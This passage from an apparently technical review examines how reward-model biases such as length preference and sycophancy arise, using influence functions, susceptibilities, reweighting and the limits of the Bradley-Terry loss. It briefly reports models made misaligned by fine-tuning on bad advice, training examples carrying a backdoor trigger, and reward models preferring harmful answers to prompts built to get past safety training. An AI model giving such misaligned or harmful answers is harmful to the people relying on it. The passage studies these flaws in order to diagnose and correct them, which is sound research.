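The choice of held-out set mattered as much as the one-weight example suggests. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which people chose the longer response, the AUC for length flips fell to 0.202. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, almost the original score. Held-out pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave only 0.620, even though people had preferred the shorter response in all of them. The size of the set mattered less, and about 50 pairs were enough.

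Min and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the original labels, without planted errors. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most harmful pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels.

| Pairs judged | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
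| Sycophancy: 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is good evidence that influence finds doubtful labels in real data. It is weaker evidence that length caused the mistakes, because the most harmful pairs will mostly have a longer chosen response, while the random pairs will include both longer and shorter ones. Random pairs with equally long chosen responses would be a fairer comparison.

The retraining results matter more than finding wrong labels, because they test whether those labels produced the flaw. Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the most harmful pairs in the sets with planted errors and trained again. After they flipped 9.84 percent of the labels in the length set, accuracy on the held-out pairs with a shorter chosen response rose from 49.9 to 64.1 percent. Training on the original labels gave 58.5 percent. These labels therefore affect how the model treats length.

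The model did not become a better judge overall, though. On held-out pairs with a longer chosen response, accuracy fell from 44.9 to 38.1 percent. Average accuracy across the two kinds of pair, weighted by the number of each, was 47 percent before the change and 49 percent after, so neither model beat guessing. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Accuracy calculated the same way rose from 64 to 70 percent, but on only 321 pairs. In both cases, the team measured the improvement partly on the pairs it had used to choose which labels to flip.

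Even when influence scores for single pairs are noisy, enough of them together can reveal a labeller's consistent habit. Min and colleagues used HelpSteer2 ratings to simulate an expert and a non-expert labeller, who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. The expert gave verbosity a negative weight and the non-expert a positive one. The researchers used influence on the expert's 432 pairs to split the non-expert's 8,218 pairs into a helpful and a harmful half, then trained a simple classifier to find weights that separate the halves. Relabelling with those weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 percent, whereas rankings based on distance lowered it.

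### Pruning preference data

If harmful pairs cause errors, removing them should produce a better reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested this in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, using about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They solved for the inverse Hessian with the conjugate gradient method, using only the 1.2 million LoRA weights. They averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint.

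Using influence to remove 10 percent of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5 percent over training on all of them. The gain was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because accuracy on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Pruning by influence beat random pruning at 10 percent, and a model trained with 15 percent of the pairs removed did about as well as one trained on all of them.

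The validation pairs were a random sample of the same kind of data, so a bias common to the whole dataset would hardly show up in them. This kind of pruning can remove noise, but it is a poor way to look for a length bias. The models also received the summaries without the original posts, which limits how well they could judge accuracy.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tested what the inverse Hessian contributes by leaving it out and ranking pairs by the dot product of gradients alone. This ranking was no better than random pruning at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30 percent of pairs it ranked most helpful cut accuracy to chance, compared with roughly 56 percent when influence functions chose the pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that curvature matters mainly for harmful pairs, where it helps distinguish a surprising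 error from ordinary noise. They used one small dataset and one model, so it is hard to say whether this holds more widely.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility estimates the same kind of effect without a Hessian. Researchers start from the trained weights and take many small random steps that keep the training loss low, which produces a set of slightly different reward models. For each model, they record the loss on a training pair and the value of the test quantity f. Giving the pair more weight would favour the models that have a low loss on it, so if those models also tend to have a low f, f will fall.

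The covariance measures this tendency to vary together. For pair m,

susceptibility of f = −Cov(f, ℓ_m − J).

The formula subtracts the average training loss J because giving one pair a larger share of the weight leaves less for the rest. As with influence, a positive value means that more weight on the pair raises f.

The two methods agree in the ten-pair example. The width of the cloud depends on how strongly the sampling is set to favour low loss. Wang and colleagues set this strength to 300, which would give w a variance of about 1/(300 × 0.24) = 0.0139. When w rises by one unit, the loss on one of the six pairs changes by −0.4 and the loss on a held-out pair with a shorter chosen response changes by +0.6. Their covariance is −0.4 × 0.6 × 0.0139 = −0.00333, so the susceptibility is +0.00333. Multiplying by 300 gives 1.0, the same as the influence calculated earlier.

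This match depends on the loss being shaped like a simple bowl near the minimum. The loss of a real network doesn't have that shape, so the cloud reflects the shape of the loss over a whole neighbourhood, whereas an influence function uses the curvature at one point.

Sampling the cloud of weights around the trained ones takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the trained weights, and collected 100 samples from each of four runs. For their Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 Skywork pairs, this took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

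### Turning susceptibilities into training weights

Susceptibilities predict how a change to the data would alter the model's behaviour. A method called patterning does the reverse: it starts with a desired change in behaviour and calculates how to weight the training pairs to produce it. *Patterning* (2026) used the method on small models, for example to speed up or delay the formation of a particular circuit. Wang and colleagues then applied it to the length and formatting bias of their reward model.

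They measured three test quantities, the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench, so each training pair had three susceptibilities. Their target was to raise the Easy loss, where style cues help, and to lower the Normal and Hard losses, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. Many sets of weights would achieve this to a first approximation. A standard tool called the pseudo-inverse picks the one that changes the weights least:

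weight of pair m = 1 + α(χ⁺t)_m.

Here χ is the table of susceptibilities, χ⁺ its pseudo-inverse, t the target and α the strength of the change, which the team tuned.

In the ten-pair example, with the single target of lowering the loss on held-out pairs whose chosen response is shorter, the formula changes each pair's weight in proportion to its influence. The influence is +1.0 for six of the pairs and −1.5 for the other four. With the right α, the six pairs get a weight of 0.833 each and the four get 1.25. The weights in each group then add up to 5, and the retrained model's weight on length is exactly zero. A larger α would make the model prefer short responses.

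The formula gave a negative weight to 5.3 percent of the Skywork pairs. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and used the weight's absolute value. This is not quite equivalent to using the negative weight. If a model scores the original chosen response 3 points higher than the rejected one, the swapped pair pushes to reduce that gap about 20 times as hard as a negative weight would.

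They then retrained from the same starting model with the same loss and compared the results over five seeds.

| Benchmark | Original data | Reweighted data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 |

The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content, since its accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The team used RM-Bench both to choose the target and to measure success, and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

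The results differed greatly between subjects. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy disappeared in chat, where both ended near 66 percent. It fell from 67 points to 42 in maths but stayed at 44 in code, so these weights did not identify the source of the style bias in code. The model may rely mostly on style there because it cannot tell good code from bad. Its accuracy on the Normal code pairs was only 52 percent.

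The weights correlate most strongly with length (−0.23 for the difference in word count), so pairs with a much longer chosen response tend to lose weight. Correlations with lists and headings are weaker and nearly vanish among pairs of similar length. Susceptibilities also highlight OffsetBias, a part of Skywork built to counter style bias. Extra weight on an average OffsetBias pair lowers the loss on hard chat comparisons almost three times as much as extra weight on an average Skywork pair.

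### A safety regression traced to 2,112 pairs

The reweighting had one serious side effect on RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these prompts is to help, but accuracy on their Easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the push against length had gone too far, because a helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal. To find refusals, they searched the training data for stock phrases. The 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Pairs in which only the chosen response was a refusal had an average weight of 0.96.

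The effect was strongest when the chosen response was more than twice as long as the refusal. These 2,112 pairs, under 3 percent of the data, had an average weight of 0.27. The formula had swapped the labels in 27 percent of them, so in those cases the model was learning to prefer refusals to helpful answers. Nearly all came from WildGuard, a safety collection. Length explains only part of their low weight, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal averaged 0.56.

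To test the explanation, the team set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1, kept the other weights and retrained. The drop on the Easy safety comparisons shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. The Hard split as a whole still improved by 14.6 points, and the RewardBench 2 score was unchanged.

These pairs are therefore a cause of most of the regression. A further control, restoring 2,112 other pairs that had lost as much weight, would show how far the effect depends on refusals. The ablation explains a flaw that the reweighting introduced, but not the length bias that the model already had.

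Wang and colleagues also fixed the problem without singling out any pairs. They set separate targets for the three splits in each of five categories, so that improving chat could no longer make safety worse. Accuracy on the Easy safety comparisons then fell by only 1.7 points, but Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 points to 4.3.

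## How far can data attribution be trusted, and do different architectures point to the same pairs?

An influence score depends on the loss and the model as well as the data, because the formula uses the gradient and curvature of one loss at the weights of one trained network. The formula gives every training pair a score, so some pairs will always rank highest, even when the flaw comes from the loss.

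### A faulty loss with balanced data

Suppose a dataset has 60 pairs of equally good responses, and people chose the longer response in exactly 30 of them. As in the ten-pair example, the reward model has a single weight w, which it adds to the longer response's score. With the Bradley-Terry loss, w would be zero. But if a mistake in the training code also subtracts 0.1w from the average loss, a preference for length lowers the computed loss. The slope of the objective is then σ(w) − 0.5 − 0.1, which reaches zero at w = 0.405.

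The 60/40 data produced the same weight with a correct loss, and the influence scores are also the same: +1.667 for each pair with a longer chosen response and −2.5 for each pair with a shorter one. Someone who saw only the ranking would conclude that the pairs with longer chosen responses cause the bias. Removing 10 of these pairs and retraining would even bring w to exactly zero.

The sum of the influence scores can reveal an extra term in the objective. When the objective is just the average loss over the pairs, the gradients cancel at the minimum, so the scores add up to zero. Here they average −0.417 because the extra term also contributes to the gradient with respect to w. But this check only detects terms added to the loss. If the loss function itself has the wrong shape, the scores still add up to zero.

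Data attribution cannot rule out the objective as the source of a flaw, because it holds the objective fixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines attribution as predicting a model's output from the weights given to its training examples. The learning algorithm stays the same, including the architecture, the optimiser and settings such as weight decay.

Changing the loss used to calculate the scores can also reorder the examples, even if training does not change. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one case, a correct document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 when they used gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, but first when they used gradients of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The cross-entropy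 gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p, so it almost vanishes for anything the model already predicts confidently.

For a preference pair, the negative log-odds is the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's. If a model scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the slope is 0.047 under the Bradley-Terry loss and 1 under negative log-odds. A ranking based on Bradley-Terry gradients could therefore miss the pairs that a reward model has learned most thoroughly, including pairs that taught it a bias.

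### Poor results on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on data in which they already knew which examples were relevant. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, prompted the model to give a harmful answer and checked whether the training example ranked as most influential was one of the 20.

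The influence methods DataInf and LiSSA succeeded at least 92 percent of the time on Llama when half the examples were harmful, but at most 7.3 percent of the time, no better than picking at random, when 8 percent were harmful. On Mistral they succeeded 10 to 21 percent of the time. A much simpler method, which ranks training examples by how similar their internal representations are to the test example's, stayed above 95 percent throughout. It was also better at finding examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour.

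Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures:

- **Approximation error.** Damping can overwhelm the Hessian, so that its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and curvature has little effect.
- **Uncertain convergence.** The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but the accuracy of the influence methods varied between checkpoints.
- **Weights and behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data moved Llama's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.2 points in one case and 91 in the other.

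The evidence for the approximation problem is fairly good, because LiSSA gave almost the same results as gradients with no Hessian. But this may reflect the amount of damping in these experiments rather than a general limit of influence functions. The comparison of distances is a weaker argument, because an influence function measures only the part of the movement that affects the test quantity. Two movements of equal length can therefore have very different scores.

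The tests also assume that the examples most like the test case are the most influential, which favours a method based on similarity. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning on the examples each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by similarity produced better models.

That advantage doesn't hold everywhere. When Yu and colleagues phrased their test questions unlike any training document, representation similarity did poorly in every setting.

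### Better estimators and harder tests

MAGIC does not require training to have converged, because it differentiates through the whole training run. It works backwards from the final model, step by step, and adds up how much each example contributed through each update. The result is called a metagradient.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data and retrained. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97. Two older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came largely from poor estimates of influence rather than from the idea itself. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, though, because each retraining kept the same starting weights and data order. Older methods are designed to predict the average over many runs, and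 some of the variation between runs comes from randomness that no method can attribute to data.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and it requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. It also takes three to five times as much compute as training for each quantity it explains. Explaining thousands of separate answers would therefore take a lot of compute, but a reward model's average length gap over a set of counterfactual pairs is a single quantity and needs only one run.

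Most studies still use estimates that need less computation, and the accuracy of these estimates depends on what the model has learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern. They kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence functions could find the sentences. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences had the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30 percent did, while plain word matching scored 100 percent.

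The other top-ranked sentences were often indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Similarly, a pair that ranks highly for length bias might show no obvious preference for length.

Repetition is a more serious problem for attribution in reward models, because a preference for long answers could easily come from thousands of pairs that each contribute very little. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of documents teaching each fact from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents that TRAK found fell from about 90 percent to under 10. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 percent.

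### Removing examples and retraining

The best test of an attribution is to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain with several seeds and compare the result with random removal.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this test to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions ten times each and had another language model grade the answers. About 45 percent were misaligned, up from under 5 percent before fine-tuning.

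The team used the graded answers to score each training example by how much it contributed to misalignment. They removed a fifth of the data in several ways and trained 12 models for each way, using four sets of starting weights and three data orders. As a further baseline, they chose which examples to remove using WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
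|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores therefore help identify what causes the misalignment. Repeating some of the remaining examples so that every model trained for the same number of steps barely changed the results. Ranking examples by length or training loss predicted very little. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking, since models trained on successive tenths of the data were generally less misaligned when those tenths were less influential.

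But removing the most influential fifth still left most of the misalignment. The bad advice as a whole is clearly a cause, since training on good versions of the same data has no comparable effect. Almost any part of it is enough, and even a random 5 percent produced about as much misalignment as the full dataset. The data could therefore still be responsible for a flaw in a reward model even if removing the top-ranked pairs barely changes it.

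An experiment with equal amounts of good and bad advice shows why retraining is a better test of attribution methods than checking labels. WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth. Some bad examples matter much more than others, and a method can find these even if it is worse at telling good examples from bad.

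Other retraining results are mixed. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), removing influential sentences reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing random ones, even though the influential sentences did not contain the pattern directly. But in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing the documents that attribution linked to broad behaviours often worked less well than removing random documents.

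### Comparing learning algorithms through their data

If several reward models have the same flaw, we can ask whether they learned it from the same pairs. One way to find out uses datamodels, which predict a model's output from the examples in its training set. Researchers train many models on random subsets and fit a linear formula:

output on a test example ≈ sum of θ_i over the training examples i in the subset.

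Each θ_i estimates how much training example i adds to the output. A datamodel describes a fixed learning algorithm, so changing the architecture, pretraining or loss requires fitting a new one. But θ_i refers to the same training example in each datamodel, so the values can be compared directly.

In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) use datamodels to compare two learning algorithms. For each test example, they subtract the part of the first algorithm's datamodel that lines up with the second's, which leaves the training examples that matter only to the first algorithm. They look for patterns in these remainders across the test set, guess which feature explains each pattern, and test each guess by adding the feature to new images.

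Researchers trained bird classifiers on the same bird images, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Adding a yellow patch raised confidence in the label "landbird" by 12 percent without pretraining but lowered it by 4 percent with pretraining. Adding a human face lowered it by 1 percent without pretraining and raised it by 4 percent with pretraining. Pretraining therefore changed which misleading features the classifiers learned.

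The same method could compare reward models trained with two different losses. Attribution would then provide some evidence about the objective, because it would no longer be fixed.

### Agreement across sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that changes to training data usually affect small and large models in similar ways. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. The datasets that gave 57-million-parameter models a low loss generally did the same for the largest models, which used 175 times as much compute. This was true even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing.

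Agreement was weaker for the smallest models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. The 57-million-parameter models also matched the largest ones less closely on individual SQuAD questions than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings.

The team also tested attribution itself on image classifiers. Scores from the largest ImageNet model had a correlation of 0.21 with the actual effects of changing its training data, and scores from models a thousand times smaller still reached 0.19. With correlations this low, the scores may miss many differences between large and small models. The models also had similar designs, so these results are evidence more about size than about architecture.

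### Agreement across model families

Paulo and colleagues compared models from different families and found much less agreement. All the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models they tested became misaligned after training on the same bad advice. For automotive advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative.

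Some of the disagreement is noise, since two runs of the same model had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. If every model's scores are about that reliable, dividing by 0.8 corrects for the noise and raises the correlations between different models from 0.3 to 0.6 to roughly 0.4 to 0.75. The models would still disagree considerably.

Retraining led to the same conclusion. When the team used scores from Qwen or Llama to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's training data, misalignment generally changed less than when it used OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. The same dataset can therefore produce a flaw in every architecture, even if the architectures depend on individual examples to different degrees.

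The closest evidence for reward models comes from Wang and colleagues, who calculated patterning weights on Gemma 2 9B to reduce length and formatting bias. They then used the same weights to train three other backbones on the reweighted Skywork pairs, without calculating new susceptibilities. The table shows the accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard splits of RM-Bench, averaged over five seeds.

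| Backbone | Gap with original data | Gap with reweighted data | Change in Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 | 17.0 | +14.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.3 | 10.5 | +16.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.4 | 13.8 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6 | 34.8 | +2.8 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the one that produced them. Llama was trained on the same pairs with the same loss and started with almost as large a gap, but the weights closed only about an eighth of it. The gain on Hard had a standard error of 1.6 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

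Wang and colleagues cite a gain of 9.2 points on Hard from SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a Llama reward model, so Llama's bias is not simply harder to remove. Llama may have learned its bias from different pairs, or the bias may come more from pretraining. The reweighting strength, which the team tuned on Gemma, may also have been wrong for Llama. Calculating susceptibilities on Llama and retraining with the resulting weights would help separate these explanations.

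### What agreement implies about the source

If several unrelated backbones ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, and removing the top-ranked pairs weakened the flaw in all of them, the preference data would be a cause in every model and the choice of backbone would matter little. But the objective could also be a cause. In the 60-pair example, any network that can detect length and trains with the faulty loss would produce the same scores, so the backbones would agree perfectly.

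The Gemma models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The weights may work on all three because of something in the preference data, or because the models start with similar tendencies and are therefore affected by the same pairs.

Partial agreement, such as that between Gemma and Llama, suggests that the data's effect depends on the backbone, if two runs of the same model agree much more closely. In that case, some pairs may teach the flaw to every model and others only to some. Researchers could test this by removing only the pairs that rank highly for every model.

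If the rankings did not agree at all, the next step would be to remove each model's own top-ranked pairs and retrain it. If this weakened the flaw in every model, the data would be a cause in each, but different pairs would be responsible. If it weakened the flaw no more than removing random pairs did, we would learn little about the source from the ranking. The scores could be mostly noise, or the flaw could be spread thinly over the whole dataset or come from the objective or pretraining. Balancing the whole dataset for the suspected feature would then be a better test of the data, because it does not depend on a ranking.

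## What does the Bradley-Terry loss get wrong even with unlimited data?

Data attribution holds the objective fixed, so it cannot show whether the loss causes a flaw. It can help to ask whether the flaw would remain with unlimited preference pairs of the same kind, a network that could give any response any score, and training that reached the lowest possible loss. If it would, the source is the objective or the kind of data; otherwise, the source is a shortage of data, a limited network or incomplete training.

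We can separate those two by asking whether another loss could avoid the flaw using the same labels. In the earlier 60/40 length example, Bradley-Terry and squared error both rank the longer response first. No loss could distinguish a preference for length from a real difference in quality without information about which pairs are equally good.

The test assumes a flexible network because a restricted one can get even consistent labels wrong. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with a single annotator, shown here with numbers filled in. Each response has two features, and the annotator values the first at 0.5 per unit and the second at 1. Response X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1), so their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and the annotator ranks Z above Y. The reward model also scores responses with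 a weighted sum of the features, but its squared weights must add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with weights of about 0.998 and 0.055, which give Y a score of 0 and Z a score of −0.09, so the model ranks Y above Z. Almost all the limited weight goes to the first feature because X's large advantage lies there.

Disagreement among annotators can limit the weights in a similar way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a reward model can then rank a response above one that every annotator prefers. This can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small networks of any fixed width above one. The cases are constructed, so they do not show how often large reward models make this mistake.

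### What the formula assumes and what it leaves open

Bradley-Terry gives each response to a prompt one score, shared by every annotator. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the model assumes each annotator sees a response's true value plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. The model therefore treats differences between annotators as random noise around a shared value.

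Under the formula, the preference rates for two pairs can also determine the rate for a third. If people choose A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69 percent. If the actual rate is different, the model can't fit all three pairs exactly, even if the preferences have a consistent order.

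The Bradley-Terry loss fails more badly when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score.

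*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) looked for such patterns in Chatbot Arena votes. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. In 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots, violations of this rule made up 4.2 percent of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations with only sampling noise (p = 0.008). The violation is probably real but small. After a correction for noise, a single score per chatbot loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The votes also combine many prompts and people, which can create cycles even if each person is consistent.

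AI labellers' preferences also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' preferences were more intransitive than noise could explain, for every model and dataset tested. Cycles matter less for the Skywork data because most of its labels come from ArmoRM's scores, which cannot form a cycle.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the scores for any one prompt can therefore all shift by the same amount without changing the loss. A reward model could score answers to maths questions around 5 and poems around 1, or the reverse, and the loss would be the same. The backbone, the starting weights and any regulariser determine the gap between prompts. This gap does not affect which answer wins for a given prompt, but it matters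 if developers compare scores across prompts, for example to discard every training example below a fixed score.

### How the loss combines annotators who disagree

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines a response's Borda count as the average probability that an annotator chooses it over another response. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts when data is unlimited, scores are unrestricted and all pairs are compared equally often.

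*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) derives the same result from the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to a response's score is the number of wins the model predicts for that response minus its number of wins in the data. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the two numbers match there. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins.

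Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Each annotator compares every pair once, which gives 15 labels. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, for 6 wins. B gets 2 wins against A and all 5 against C, for 7 wins. C gets the remaining 2. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though 60 percent of the annotators prefer A to B.

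| Comparison | Share of annotators | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

More labels from the same annotators would not change these predictions. A model that reads both responses together and predicts each pair separately would learn 60, 60 and 100 percent, and so preserve the preference for A over B.

That model changes both the read-out and the formula, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. To change only the loss, we can keep one score per response and count the labels that the scores contradict. The order A, B, C contradicts 4 of the 15 labels and B, A, C contradicts 5, so minimizing the count puts A first. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore a cause of the reversal. However, developers cannot easily switch to the counting loss because it gives no useful gradient for training.

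Ranking B first is a flaw only if the scores are supposed to follow majority preferences. Two of the five annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B may be the better compromise.

Bradley-Terry's ranking also depends on the mix of pairs. If the annotators compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs, Bradley-Terry puts A first, while the counting loss puts A first whatever the mix. So the loss and the dataset interact, and "unlimited data" has to mean unlimited data with the same mix of pairs.

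The same reversal can happen even when everyone would agree on the ranking after careful thought. In an example from Xing, that ranking is A, B, C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. A could be an answer whose accuracy takes effort to check, and B a polished answer that is obviously better than C. If people pick A over B and A over C 60 percent of the time, and B over C 88 percent of the time, the majority is right about every pair, but Bradley-Terry again puts B first.

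Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the instructions that annotators followed. In one of Anthropic's datasets, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4 percent of the time. The figure was 3.7 percent with only the harmlessness labels and 25.1 percent with both. This fits the idea that training averages over the two sets of instructions. But only the data changed between the three models, so the comparison does not show that a different loss would have done better.

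### When the labels lack the answer

Suppose the target is the highest average benefit to people, and 60 percent mildly prefer A while 40 percent strongly prefer B. The first row of the table gives example numbers for this case. In the second row, the 60 percent strongly prefer A and the 40 percent mildly prefer B.

| 60% of people | 40% of people | Labels favouring A | A's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
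| Prefer A by 0.1 | Prefer B by 0.8 | 60% | −0.26 |
| Prefer A by 0.8 | Prefer B by 0.1 | 60% | +0.44 |

B is better on average in the first population and A is better in the second. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations produce the same labels. Any given loss and network will then produce the same scores for both populations, so the ranking must be wrong for at least one of them because of the data the developers collected.

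Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities. They illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves the majority a little time but harms the minority a great deal. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) extends the problem to the language model trained afterwards, showing that even unlimited, noiseless comparisons cannot guarantee that the model is nearly optimal.

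A different kind of data could help. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting the strength of preferences as well as their direction. If annotators could report utilities accurately, ordinary regression on those reports would recover the average utility. In practice, people use rating scales differently, so ratings introduce their own errors.

Sometimes the strength of a preference is already known, but is lost when the data is converted to comparisons. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks control policies, which are programs that choose an agent's actions. In its example, one policy always completes 80 or 90 percent of a task, while another completes all of it 70 percent of the time and none of it otherwise. The first policy has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.7, but it loses about 70 percent of head-to-head comparisons. More data therefore makes Bradley-Terry more likely to rank the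 two policies in the wrong order.

Labels can also hide why people disagree. An even split could come from two groups with opposite tastes, or from people who see no difference and have to guess. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way labels cannot distinguish these cases, however good the estimator. Letting annotators abstain would at least show how many had no preference.

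Real labels may carry some information about strength of preference, because people probably choose less consistently when they care less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by giving each person their own Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing A is σ(β × A's advantage for that person), where β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, the people in the first row who mildly prefer A choose it only 62 percent of the time, while those who strongly prefer B choose A 2 percent of the time. Overall, A gets 38 percent of the choices instead of 60 percent, and Bradley-Terry correctly ranks B first.

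This doesn't always work, because the sigmoid flattens out and makes strong and very strong preferences look alike. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person labels one pair and β is large, the best response can have about β/2 times the average utility of whatever any given method picks. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit. It fits a model of pairwise preferences and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. The worst case for the usual reward model is at least about twice as bad. So even when the labels don't allow any method to guarantee the best response, the choice of objective can still affect how much average utility is lost.

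### What training recovers when the assumptions fail

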